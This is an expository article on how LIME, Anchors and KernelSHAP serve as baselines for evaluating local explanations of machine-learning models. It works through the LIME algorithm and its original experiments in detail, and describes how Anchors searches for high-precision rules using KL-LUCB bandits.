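# LIME, Anchors and SHAP as Baselines for Evaluating Local Explanations of Machine Learning Models

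## What a local explanation is and what a baseline is for

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing local explanations, called explainers, and they usually judge a new one by comparing it with a few older ones, or baselines. Three baselines appear often: LIME (2016), which fits a small linear model around the input; KernelSHAP (2017), which uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among the input's features; and Anchors (2018), which searches for an if-then rule under which the prediction stays the same.

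Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and a loan officer has to explain the decision to the applicant. The model may be a set of several hundred decision trees or a neural network with millions of parameters, and the officer cannot find the reason by reading either one. The officer can, however, enter another application and see what the model outputs. A model that is examined only through its inputs and outputs is called a black box.

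An explainer can give the applicant two kinds of explanation. An attribution gives each feature a number, showing for example that the short credit history counted heavily towards refusal and the low debt somewhat against it. A rule gives conditions, such as a credit history under ten years and an income under 40,000, and the model refuses nearly everyone who meets both, whatever the rest of the form contains.

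Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, work through both forms for an invented applicant, who in their version gets the loan. A rule that guarantees approval might need six conditions, from the age of the account to the years in employment. Two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and debt of at most 30% of income, nearly guarantee it, since only 2% of applicants who meet both are refused. They then have the model output an interest rate, which is 8% for this applicant. A rule can name the features that matter here, but not how much each one raises or lowers the rate. Weights show this, with the low debt subtracting 3 points and the short credit history adding 11 to give 8. But the weights don't show which other applicants they hold for.

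### Explaining from outside the model

Both forms of answer are post-hoc, meaning they come after training and leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach ante-hoc. Some post-hoc explainers need access to a model's internals, but LIME, Anchors and KernelSHAP are model-agnostic, meaning they need only queries and so work on any model.

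Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for this restriction in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A bank can replace its model with a more accurate one and keep the format of its explanations, and it can compare two candidate models even if their internals have nothing in common. They also conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where an exact explanation is legally or ethically required.

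A model's input features are often of no use to a reader. A text classifier may work on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), and an image classifier on raw pixels. The explainer therefore describes the input using words, patches of neighbouring pixels, or conditions such as "debt at most 30% of income", each either present or absent. These parts form the interpretable representation, which limits what an explanation can express. If the patches cut across the lines of text in a scanned letter, no explanation that uses them can pick out a single word.

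To find out what a part of the input contributes, the explainer removes it and queries the black box again. The rule for drawing these altered copies is called the perturbation distribution. Most models do not accept inputs with missing parts, so removal has to be defined. Knab and colleagues list the usual substitutes: the mean pixel value for an image patch, a randomly drawn or fixed value for a table column, and a placeholder or nothing at all for a word. Some of the resulting copies are unlike anything in the training data, such as a 23-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the model is extrapolating on such inputs. For this reason, Xing and Lagniez (2026), who explain classifiers of three-dimensional scans in *MiSS*, fill the gaps from a bank of realistic patches. They also state that their guarantee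 holds only relative to the input, the division into parts, the replacement procedure and the chosen threshold, and much the same is true of an anchor's guarantee.

An explainer such as LIME uses the black box's outputs to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near the input being explained. A straight line cannot match a complicated function everywhere, but it may approximate the function well enough around a single point. Ribeiro and colleagues use the sentence "This is not bad." as an example. One can explain why a classifier labels it positive without being able to explain the whole classifier.

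### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

Write f for the black box, x for the input, g for the surrogate and D for the perturbation distribution around x. Local fidelity is the closeness of g to f near x, and a common way to express the error is the expected squared gap between their outputs on altered copies z:

E[(f(z) − g(z))²], with z drawn from D.

A rule A has no outputs to compare, so people who work with rules use two other quantities, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines in the usual way. With D as the source of the inputs they are:

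precision(A) = P[f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A]

coverage(A) = P[z satisfies A]

The two-condition loan rule above has a precision of 98%. An anchor is a rule that x satisfies and that has high precision. Coverage is also needed because a rule can easily reach high precision by being so narrow that hardly anyone except the applicant meets it. All three formulas depend on D, so a figure for fidelity, precision or coverage means little to a reader who does not know D.

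Faithfulness, the broader notion, is how correctly an explanation represents what the model does. Local fidelity is one test of it. Other tests delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls, keep only those features and check whether the prediction holds, or retrain the model without them and measure the loss of accuracy. Sarpong and Commey stress that these tests are not equivalent. They also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with human judgement. If the bank's model relies on the applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation will include the postcode, but a loan officer who expected to see income may well think the explanation is bad.

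Stability is how little an explanation changes between repeated runs or between nearly identical inputs. Explainers of this family draw their altered copies at random, so the same applicant can get different lists of reasons on different runs. Stability alone is little evidence that an explainer is good, since one that gave "income" as the reason for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

### Why a new method needs an old one beside it

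A bank can check its model's predictions against the record of who repaid, but there is no comparable record for checking explanations. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two possible meanings of truth here, the features that determine the outcome in the world and the features that influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones. Explainers are meant to identify the second set, and they are needed because those features can't simply be looked up.

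Even full knowledge of a model does not always settle how much each feature contributed to a decision. For example, a model might reject any applicant with a short credit history or high debt. If an applicant has both faults, removing only one does not change the rejection, so neither feature counts when judged by removal. But adding either fault to an applicant with none causes a rejection, which suggests that each counts in full. One could also split responsibility evenly between them. All three answers describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey therefore hold that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, and comes down to which mathematical properties one wants an attribution to have.

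Researchers can turn to people instead. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a well-known division of evaluations into tests with domain experts on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and scores computed without people. The field relies heavily on computed scores. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) observe in *XAI-Units* that these scores typically give only a rough indication of how a method performs relative to its competitors. They address this by constructing models whose workings they know. A fidelity error of 0.04 is hard to interpret alone, but if an established method gets 0.09 on the same inputs, researchers can at least report that the method they are testing had a lower error.

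The baseline is the established method that a new explainer is compared with. Beating it shows that the new explainer did better by the score used on the inputs tested, but both methods could still be poor.

"Baseline" has a second meaning in this literature, and the two are easily confused. Many papers use the word for the input value that stands in for an absent feature, such as a black or blurred image or the average income. Sarpong and Commey use it both for this value and for Anchors as a method to compare against. "Reference input" is a clearer name for the stand-in value, and the choice of that value affects the explanation a good deal. If a refused applicant earns exactly the average income, replacing that income with the average changes nothing, so income gets no share of the blame. If the reference input is a rich applicant instead, income may get most of it.

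### How common these baselines are

Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025, though a paper can cite LIME without comparing another method with it. Sarpong and Commey say that Anchors is widely used as a baseline, but give no count. Recent papers include examples of comparisons with both methods. Koriche and colleagues compare their method with LIME and with MAPLE, another local linear explainer. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compares a method for networks that recognise traffic signs and handwritten characters with LIME and Anchors, among other methods. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) uses Anchors, LIME and SHAP as its three single-explainer baselines. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*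 (Chagas, Viana and colleagues, 2026) compares logic-based explanations with widely used heuristic methods, and names LIME and Anchors as the common ones that lack guarantees of correctness.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) studies LIME and KernelSHAP partly because they are widely used, and this kind of choice makes them more widely used still. Convenience probably helps too, since free software libraries include them and they run on any model, but neither popularity nor convenience is evidence that they explain well.

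### Five choices behind every comparison

Comparing a new explainer with a baseline requires choosing a black box, the baseline's settings, the test inputs, a measure and a lower bound. Changing any of these choices can change which explainer performs better.

The black box comes first because some are easier to imitate than others. For example, a linear surrogate can closely approximate a nearly linear model. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), which reproduces the original Anchors experiments, uses boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on three tabular datasets about income, reoffending and loans. Results from those datasets may not hold for photographs. The output given to the explainer also matters, since the probability of a refusal contains more information than a yes or no.

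A baseline can lose because of its settings without anyone noticing. LIME's settings include the number of samples, the way the input is cut into parts, and the kernel width, which determines how fast the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance from the input. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to how document images are cut, a step that people often treat as an implementation detail. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines a similar question for tables, where a column such as age may be entered as exact years or as bands. Sarpong and Commey have proposed a ten-item checklist of what an attribution study should report, including the reference input, the sampling design and the random seeds. Most of it applies to the baseline as much as to the new method. If researchers tune their own explainer but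 leave LIME at its defaults, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort.

Some test inputs are easier to explain than others. When an input is far from the border between approval and refusal, almost every altered copy keeps the original prediction, so almost any rule is precise. Some explainers also return no explanation for some inputs. *ReasonX* (2026), which averages over 100 test cases, describes a rule explainer that may return nothing when its surrogate is not confident enough, whereas Anchors always returns a rule. Readers of such an average need to know how the missing cases were handled.

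An evaluation measure can favour one method by design. LIME minimises a squared gap and Anchors seeks precision, so each has an advantage on measures close to what it optimises. Some measures also require feature weights to rank, which a rule does not have. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) therefore gives each feature in a rule the weight 1 − n_i/n, where n is the number of rows in the dataset and n_i is the number whose value for that feature falls within the rule's range. In a dataset of 1,000 applicants, a condition that 200 meet gets a weight of 0.8, and one that 900 meet gets 0.1. The paper assumes that an important feature has to stay within a narrow range for the prediction to hold. But the weight depends on how common the values are in the data, so a rare condition would score highly even if it contributed nothing to the rule. A ranking based on these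 weights therefore tests the conversion as well as Anchors.

The lower bound is the score that a random explanation would get. Deleting an applicant's features one by one will usually change the prediction eventually, whatever the order, so a fall in the prediction is informative only when compared with the fall under a random order. Sarpong and Commey describe deletion tests in these terms. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) applies the same idea to stability by comparing LIME and SHAP with an explainer that assigns random scores. If LIME does no better than the random explainer, outperforming LIME is not evidence that a method is good.

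## LIME and the methods it was first tested against

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* They designed their experiments around two decisions, whether to act on a single prediction and whether to deploy a model at all. Their baselines were an older gradient-based explainer, a procedure that deletes words one at a time, and a random choice of words. LIME outperformed all three in every comparison they reported, although several of the tests suited it.

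### What LIME minimises

The black box receives the input x, and the surrogate receives its interpretable representation x′, a string of ones and zeros marking which parts are present or absent. An altered copy also has two forms, z for the black box and z′ for the surrogate, where z′ is x′ with some of its ones changed to zeros.

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), over all g in G.

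G is a family of surrogates that a person could read, such as short decision trees or linear models. L measures how unfaithful g is to the black box f near x, and π_x determines what counts as near. Ω measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Without Ω, the solution could be a linear model with a thousand weights, which is too many for a person to read.

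Ribeiro and colleagues worked out the linear case, where g(z′) = w · z′ and each word has one weight. Their choices for the loss and the kernel were:

L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over the altered copies

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs on each copy, with closer copies given more weight. D is the distance from the original, such as cosine distance for text or straight-line distance for images, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 if σ is 1, 0.37 if σ is 0.5, and 0.02 if σ is 0.25. In a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one class, so a model with several classes needs a separate explanation for each. Ω limits the explanation to K words by being zero up to that number and infinite above it.

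The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Draw N altered copies. For each copy, choose at random how many parts to keep, then choose at random which ones.
2. Turn every copy back into text or an image and record the black box's output. In an image, missing patches become grey.
3. Give every copy its kernel weight.
4. Select K parts with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero.
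5. Fit the weights of those K parts by weighted least squares.

In step 1, LIME draws the number of words before choosing which ones, so nearly complete copies, which the kernel weights most heavily, are as common as half-length ones. If LIME instead tossed a coin for each word of a 100-word review, nearly all the copies would keep between 35 and 65 words.

Step 4 uses the Lasso as a shortcut, because finding the best ten words out of a hundred exactly would mean comparing about 17 trillion combinations. The Lasso adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. When the penalty is high enough, all weights are zero, and as it falls, words enter the model a few at a time until K are included. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected words, so LIME refits those weights without the penalty. In a short companion paper with the same title, Ribeiro and colleagues also allow other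 methods, such as forward selection, which adds the most useful word at each step.

With 5,000 copies, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the kernel weights made LIME fairly robust to the randomness of step 1, but in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) list that randomness as one of three sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

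### "Not bad" in numbers

In an invented example, a sentiment model scores the sentence "This is not bad." Only "not" and "bad" can be removed, so there are four possible copies, including the original. The kernel gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The table also shows the surrogate's outputs when LIME uses those weights and when it weights all four copies equally.

| Words present | Black box, P(positive) | Kernel weight | Surrogate, kernel weights | Surrogate, equal weights |
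|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| "not" alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| "bad" alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.15 |

With an intercept, which linear regression normally includes, the two surrogates are

kernel weights: g = −0.1 + 0.5 · not + 0.4 · bad

equal weights: g = 0.15 + 0.3 · not + 0.2 · bad

Only the kernel differs between the two cases, yet the weight of "bad" doubles. This happens because the effect of "not" depends on whether "bad" is present. "Not" raises the probability by 0.8 when "bad" is there and lowers it by 0.2 when "bad" is missing. A linear surrogate has only one weight for "not", so it averages the two effects. If all copies count equally, the average is 0.3. The kernel makes copies close to the original sentence count more, which raises the average to 0.5. If the copy with neither word were left out,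 the weights would rise to 0.8 for "not" and 0.7 for "bad".

No choice of kernel removes the underlying problem. For the black box, the output with both words, minus the two outputs with one word, plus the output with neither, is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0. For any linear surrogate, the same sum is zero because the weights and the intercept cancel. The surrogate's errors, added and subtracted in the same way, must therefore total 1.0, and the choice of kernel only determines how that total is divided among the four copies. Equal weights give an error of 0.25 on each copy. The kernel gives errors of 0.1 on the original sentence, 0.2 on each copy with one word, and 0.5 on the copy with neither.

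The model gives "bad" alone a 0.1 probability of being positive, lower than the 0.4 it gives a sentence with neither word. The combination of "not" and "bad" makes the sentence positive, which a list of separate weights can't show. A reader who sees "not +0.5, bad +0.4" could easily conclude that the model treats "bad" as a positive word.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too non-linear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggested estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the example, R² is 0.65 with the kernel weights and 0.34 with equal weights. If the copy with neither word had zero weight, R² would be 1, but the surrogate would give that copy an impossible probability of −0.6. A high R²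 can therefore come from a narrow kernel as well as from a good explanation.

### Three methods to beat

The gradient explainer comes from work by Baehrens and colleagues in 2010 and uses a technique called Parzen windows. It builds a smooth imitation of the whole black box out of known inputs x_i. To estimate the probability of class c at a point x, it lets the surrounding inputs vote, with closer ones counting for more:

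p(c | x) = Σ k(x − x_i) over inputs of class c, divided by Σ k(x − x_i) over all inputs

Here k is a function that decreases with distance. The gradient of p at x measures how fast the probability changes with each feature, and the explanation is the K features with the largest absolute gradients. Because p imitates the model globally, it may be inaccurate around any particular input, and its gradient is close to zero wherever the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. Imitating the model is harder with text. According to *How do you explain that?* (Maas, 2020), a student research report that reran two of the LIME experiments, the review datasets have about 20,000 different words but only 2,000 reviews each, so few reviews are near one another.

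Greedy removal, which resembles a method by Martens and Provost for explaining document classifiers, repeatedly deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class until the prediction changes or it has deleted K words. In the sentence "This is not bad.", deleting "not" lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.9 to 0.1, while deleting "bad" lowers it to 0.2. Greedy removal therefore deletes "not", which changes the prediction, and returns "not" as the whole explanation, without any weights.

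The random baseline picks K words from the input, which gives the lower bound.

Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 and tuned both Parzen and LIME by cross-validation, trying several settings and keeping those that did best on held-out data. This was fair to Parzen, but they did not give the methods the same number of queries. LIME queried the model on 15,000 altered copies per explanation, while a greedy search that tries every remaining word at each of ten steps needs 955 queries for a review with 100 different words.

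### Finding the words a model uses

Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness on models that were themselves interpretable. They trained sparse logistic regression and decision trees to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each dataset. They limited both kinds of model to at most ten words for any one review, so they could look up which words the model had used. They scored explanations by recall, the share of those words that an explanation contained.

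LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets. Parzen's was low throughout. Greedy removal roughly matched Parzen on logistic regression but did much worse on decision trees.

Greedy removal was bound to struggle on trees because it looks at one deletion at a time. Suppose a tree calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "gripping", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so greedy removal scores neither word higher than "the". LIME also deletes words together, so some of its copies of the review lack both words, and with the four kernel weights from the earlier example it gives each of them +0.3. This is a real advantage of LIME, but the comparison only covers one weak design. A deletion method that tried pairs of words would not have the same flaw.

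The 90% figure measures recall, which does not penalize an explanation for naming words the model didn't use. Maas found that although the models were allowed ten words per review, logistic regression used only two or three on average, and the trees used about 1.5. Each explainer could name ten words, so an explanation could reach perfect recall even if eight of them had no influence on the model. Recall also ignores the order of the words and whether their weights have the right sign.

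Maas then made the logistic regression test harder by letting the model use more words. The average number of words an explainer had to find in a review rose to 9.5 for books and 9.8 for DVDs, counting only the ten most important in any review. Every explainer's recall fell, and Parzen's fell by more than 20 percentage points on books, but LIME still had higher recall than Parzen on both datasets. He did not change the trees, because a tree grown just to use more words per review would not resemble one that anybody would deploy.

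Maas got the opposite result on one dataset, reviews of kitchen products, where Parzen had higher recall than LIME with logistic regression. The dataset is an option in *lime experiments*, the code for the original tests. Ribeiro and colleagues omitted their results on electronics and kitchen reviews for lack of space, reporting only that they were similar. Maas's result covers one dataset and one simple model, in a report without peer review. Still, LIME's lead over Parzen in this test was less general than the published charts suggest.

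### Simulated users and words they distrust

Recall can be measured only when the words a model uses are known. To test explanations of more complicated models, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who distrusts certain features, as one might distrust the header of an email. They marked a random 25% of all words as untrustworthy. If deleting those words from a review changed the prediction, they labelled the prediction untrustworthy; otherwise, they labelled it trustworthy. The simulated user had to guess the label from the explanation alone.

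They scored the guesses by F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of trustworthy predictions that were trusted, and is high only if both shares are high. The black boxes were logistic regression (LR), nearest neighbours (NN), a random forest on averaged word embeddings (RF) and a support vector machine (SVM). The figures are percentages averaged over 100 runs.

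| Black box and reviews | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR, books | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| NN, books | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| RF, books | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| SVM, books | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| LR, DVDs | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| NN, DVDs | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| RF, DVDs | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| SVM, DVDs | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

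Much of the large gap between LIME and Parzen on one side and greedy removal and random choice on the other comes from the different rules the simulated user applied to them. For LIME and Parzen, the user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words and withheld trust only if the surrogate's prediction changed. Greedy removal and random choice give no weights, so the user withheld trust if even one untrustworthy word appeared in the list. Each word had a 75% chance of being trustworthy, so a list of ten had about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of containing no untrustworthy words. Even a perfect list of ten influential words would therefore lead the user to reject almost every prediction.

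That leaves Parzen as the informative comparison. LIME's lead over it ranges from 1.9 points on the random forests to 12.6 points on logistic regression for books. Part of this lead may come from how the test defines trust. The test deletes the untrustworthy words and queries the black box again. LIME fits its surrogate on copies altered in this way, whereas Parzen learns from intact reviews, so LIME should do well at predicting the effect of deletions. The recall test similarly favors LIME, because its models take the presence or absence of words as input and LIME states its explanations in the same form. Neither test included other changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

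Maas found that the original scoring favoured Parzen because it ignored whether an explainer's surrogate agreed with the black box before anyone removed a word. He corrected this by multiplying F1 by the share of reviews on which the two agreed at the start. For the same four kinds of classifier on books and DVDs, Parzen then scored between 47.5 and 65.6, and LIME between 80.3 and 97.4. LIME's lowest scores were on nearest neighbours. The correction considerably widens LIME's advantage over Parzen, at least in a test based on deleting words.

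### Choosing which explanations to show

A single explanation gives little evidence of whether a whole model is fit for use, and reading 2,000 of them is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which selects a small and varied set of explanations. "Submodular" refers to diminishing returns, meaning that an explanation adds less when the reader has already seen others like it.

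The procedure puts the absolute weights from all explanations into a table W, with a row for each input i and a column for each word j. The importance of a word is I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), and the score of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words in it, counting each word once. Suppose the explanations of two reviews both contain only "plot" and "boring", the explanation of a third contains only "shipping", and all weights are 1. "Plot" and "boring" then have an importance of 1.41 each, and "shipping" has 1. The procedure first chooses one of the two identical explanations, which adds 2.83 to the score. The other would then add nothing and the third would add 1, so a reader with time for two explanations sees one of the first two and the third. Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large collections, but choosing the explanation that adds the most at each step guarantees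 at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible score.

Ribeiro et al. first tested the procedure with simulated users who chose between two random forests. They added ten artificial words to the reviews. Each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but equally often in both classes in the test data. A forest that relied on these words would therefore do well in validation but worse on the test data. They kept only pairs of forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. The simulated user treated any artificial word in the explanations as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions.

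Over 800 runs, LIME led the simulated user to the better forest more often than greedy removal did, regardless of how the explanations were selected. Submodular pick helped most when the user saw only a few explanations. Parzen did little better than chance, so the paper leaves it out of the chart. Unlike real people, however, the simulated user recognised every artificial word as soon as it appeared.

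Submodular pick also requires each column of W to mean the same thing for every input. This works for text, where the columns are words, but not for images, because the patches of one photograph have no counterparts in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem to future work. Grassal (2018), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, suggests naming each patch by its content, such as "dog's head", which would take a lot of manual work.

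### Crowd workers and two classifiers

The tests with people used a well-known collection of posts from online discussion groups, with the task of telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. A support vector machine reached 94.0% accuracy on the original test split. LIME's explanations showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

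Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand and trained a second classifier, which had a lower accuracy on the original test split, 88.6%. They then tested both classifiers outside the discussion groups, on 819 web pages about each subject. The original classifier got 57.3% right and the second got 69.0%, so choosing by accuracy on the test split would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the web pages.

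They showed explanations from both classifiers side by side to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. One hundred workers took part in each of four settings, which combined LIME or greedy removal with submodular or random pick. Most workers chose correctly in every setting. LIME did better than greedy removal with both pick methods, and submodular pick greatly improved the results. Grassal estimates from the chart that about 90% of workers chose correctly in the best setting, LIME with submodular pick.

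This is good evidence that lists of influential words can help laypeople spot a bad model. It is weaker evidence for LIME in particular, because greedy removal did well too. The study also had no group that saw the documents without explanations. And the flaw was easy to spot in a list of words, since "Host" obviously has nothing to do with God. A classifier that misread negation would have been much harder to catch this way, because a list of individual words doesn't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad" in "not bad".

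In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words each, and their deletions produced ten new classifiers. Five people then worked on each of those, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Grassal reports an average accuracy gain of about 20% on the web pages after three rounds. Workers removed an average of 200 words along each path with submodular pick and 157 with random pick, and submodular pick produced better classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in both groups, so the experiment compares two ways of selecting explanations and does not test whether greedy removal would have worked as well.

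### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the paper's last and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow in the background. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

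Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow in the background and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same ten images with LIME explanations. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

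| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is more informative because it shows that the students moved towards the correct diagnosis as well as becoming more suspicious. But the experiment had no control group. Answering the same questions twice about the same ten images may have prompted some students to look harder, and 12 had already thought of the snow without help. The experiment also did not include another explainer, so any method that highlights the background might have had the same effect.

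The flaw was also one that image patches can show, because the snow and the animal occupy different patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone. No selection of patches can reveal this, because the tone is in every patch.

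## Anchors tested against LIME

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had published LIME two years earlier, objected that a linear explanation does not show which other inputs it applies to. They proposed if-then rules instead, and compared the two methods by testing how well people could use the explanations to predict the black box's output on new inputs. In most of the tests, people who saw rules made fewer mistakes than people who saw LIME's weights, but they also made predictions for fewer inputs.

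### Where a linear explanation applies

Their example is a neural network that labels sentences as positive or negative. It labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will expect "not" to make the sentence more positive, when it makes it more negative. LIME's weights may be accurate near each sentence, but LIME does not give the range of sentences they hold for.

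To use the neighbourhood defined by LIME's kernel, a reader would have to compute the distance between a new input and the original one, which is impractical to do mentally. Adding up the weights also takes effort.

In the workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already named three things to measure about people trying to predict a model: how often they think they can (coverage), how often they are then right (precision), and how much work it takes them (effort). The 2018 paper also defines precision and coverage for a rule, so that an algorithm can search for rules that score well.

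### What counts as an anchor

For a rule A, prec(A) is its precision as defined earlier, the share of altered copies satisfying A that keep the original label. Coverage is again the share of all altered copies that satisfy A. An anchor should have a precision of at least τ. Queries alone can only estimate the precision of a rule, so Ribeiro and colleagues require

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

and choose the rule with the highest coverage among those that qualify. The two settings allow for different errors. If τ is 0.95, the black box may give a different output on up to 5% of the copies that satisfy the rule. If δ is 0.05, there is also a chance of up to 5% that the samples were misleading and the rule's true precision is below 95%. Later researchers replaced the sampling with exact checks for some kinds of model.

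Anchors perturbs each type of data differently. In a table, it fixes the columns named in the rule and copies the other values from another person in the validation data. The copied values are consistent with each other but may conflict with the fixed ones. In text, it replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech. In a photograph, it covers the patches outside the rule with parts of a second photograph, whereas LIME would turn them grey. This produced pictures of a beagle's face on a human body or under water, and the Inception network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for some of them, even without the dog's legs.

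Some of the rules exposed models' faults as quickly as LIME's snow example had. A system that answered questions about a photograph had the one-word anchor "What", because it answered "dog" to almost any question containing that word, including one about a toenail in a flowchart. A model that predicted re-arrest after prison had an anchor that included being male and black, which the researchers took as evidence that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

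### The search

A review with 100 different words has about 75 million possible five-word rules, so the algorithm builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule, which every copy satisfies. In each round it tries adding each remaining condition, estimates the precision of the resulting rules, and continues with the best.

The estimates cost queries, and spending the same number on every candidate would waste most of them. The algorithm therefore treats the candidates as the arms of a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. To pull an arm is to draw one copy that satisfies the candidate rule and query the black box, and the pull pays 1 if the label stays the same. The aim is to find the arm with the highest average payout in as few pulls as possible. The method, KL-LUCB, comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity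 in Bandit Subset Selection*, and it works as follows when the search keeps a single rule:

1. Give each candidate an estimated precision p̂, a lower bound and an upper bound.
2. Find the leader, which has the highest estimate, and the challenger, which has the highest upper bound among the rest.
3. Draw one more copy for each of these two and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the challenger's upper bound is no more than ε above the leader's lower bound.

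If A* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the chosen rule A then satisfies

P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The bounds are the lowest and highest values q for which n · kl(p̂, q) ≤ β, where n is the number of pulls so far, β is a cut-off that rises as δ falls, and

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives tighter bounds for rules that are nearly always right. For example, with a simple cut-off of β = ln(1/δ) and δ = 0.05, β is 3.0. After 100 pulls, the lower bound is then about 0.12 below an estimate of 0.50 but only 0.07 below an estimate of 0.95.

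To decide whether the best candidate in a round is an anchor, the algorithm keeps sampling it until its lower bound is above τ or its upper bound is below τ. Under the same simple cut-off, 59 copies in a row would have to keep the label before a rule's lower bound passed 0.95. The real cut-off has to be stricter, because the algorithm checks its bounds repeatedly and compares many rules.

If the algorithm keeps only one rule, it can't undo a poor early choice, and it returns the shortest anchor it finds, which may not have the highest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps B rules in each round. The search discards any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can't raise coverage, and uses KL-LUCB to pick the B most precise of the rest. When no candidates remain, it returns the anchor with the highest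 coverage.

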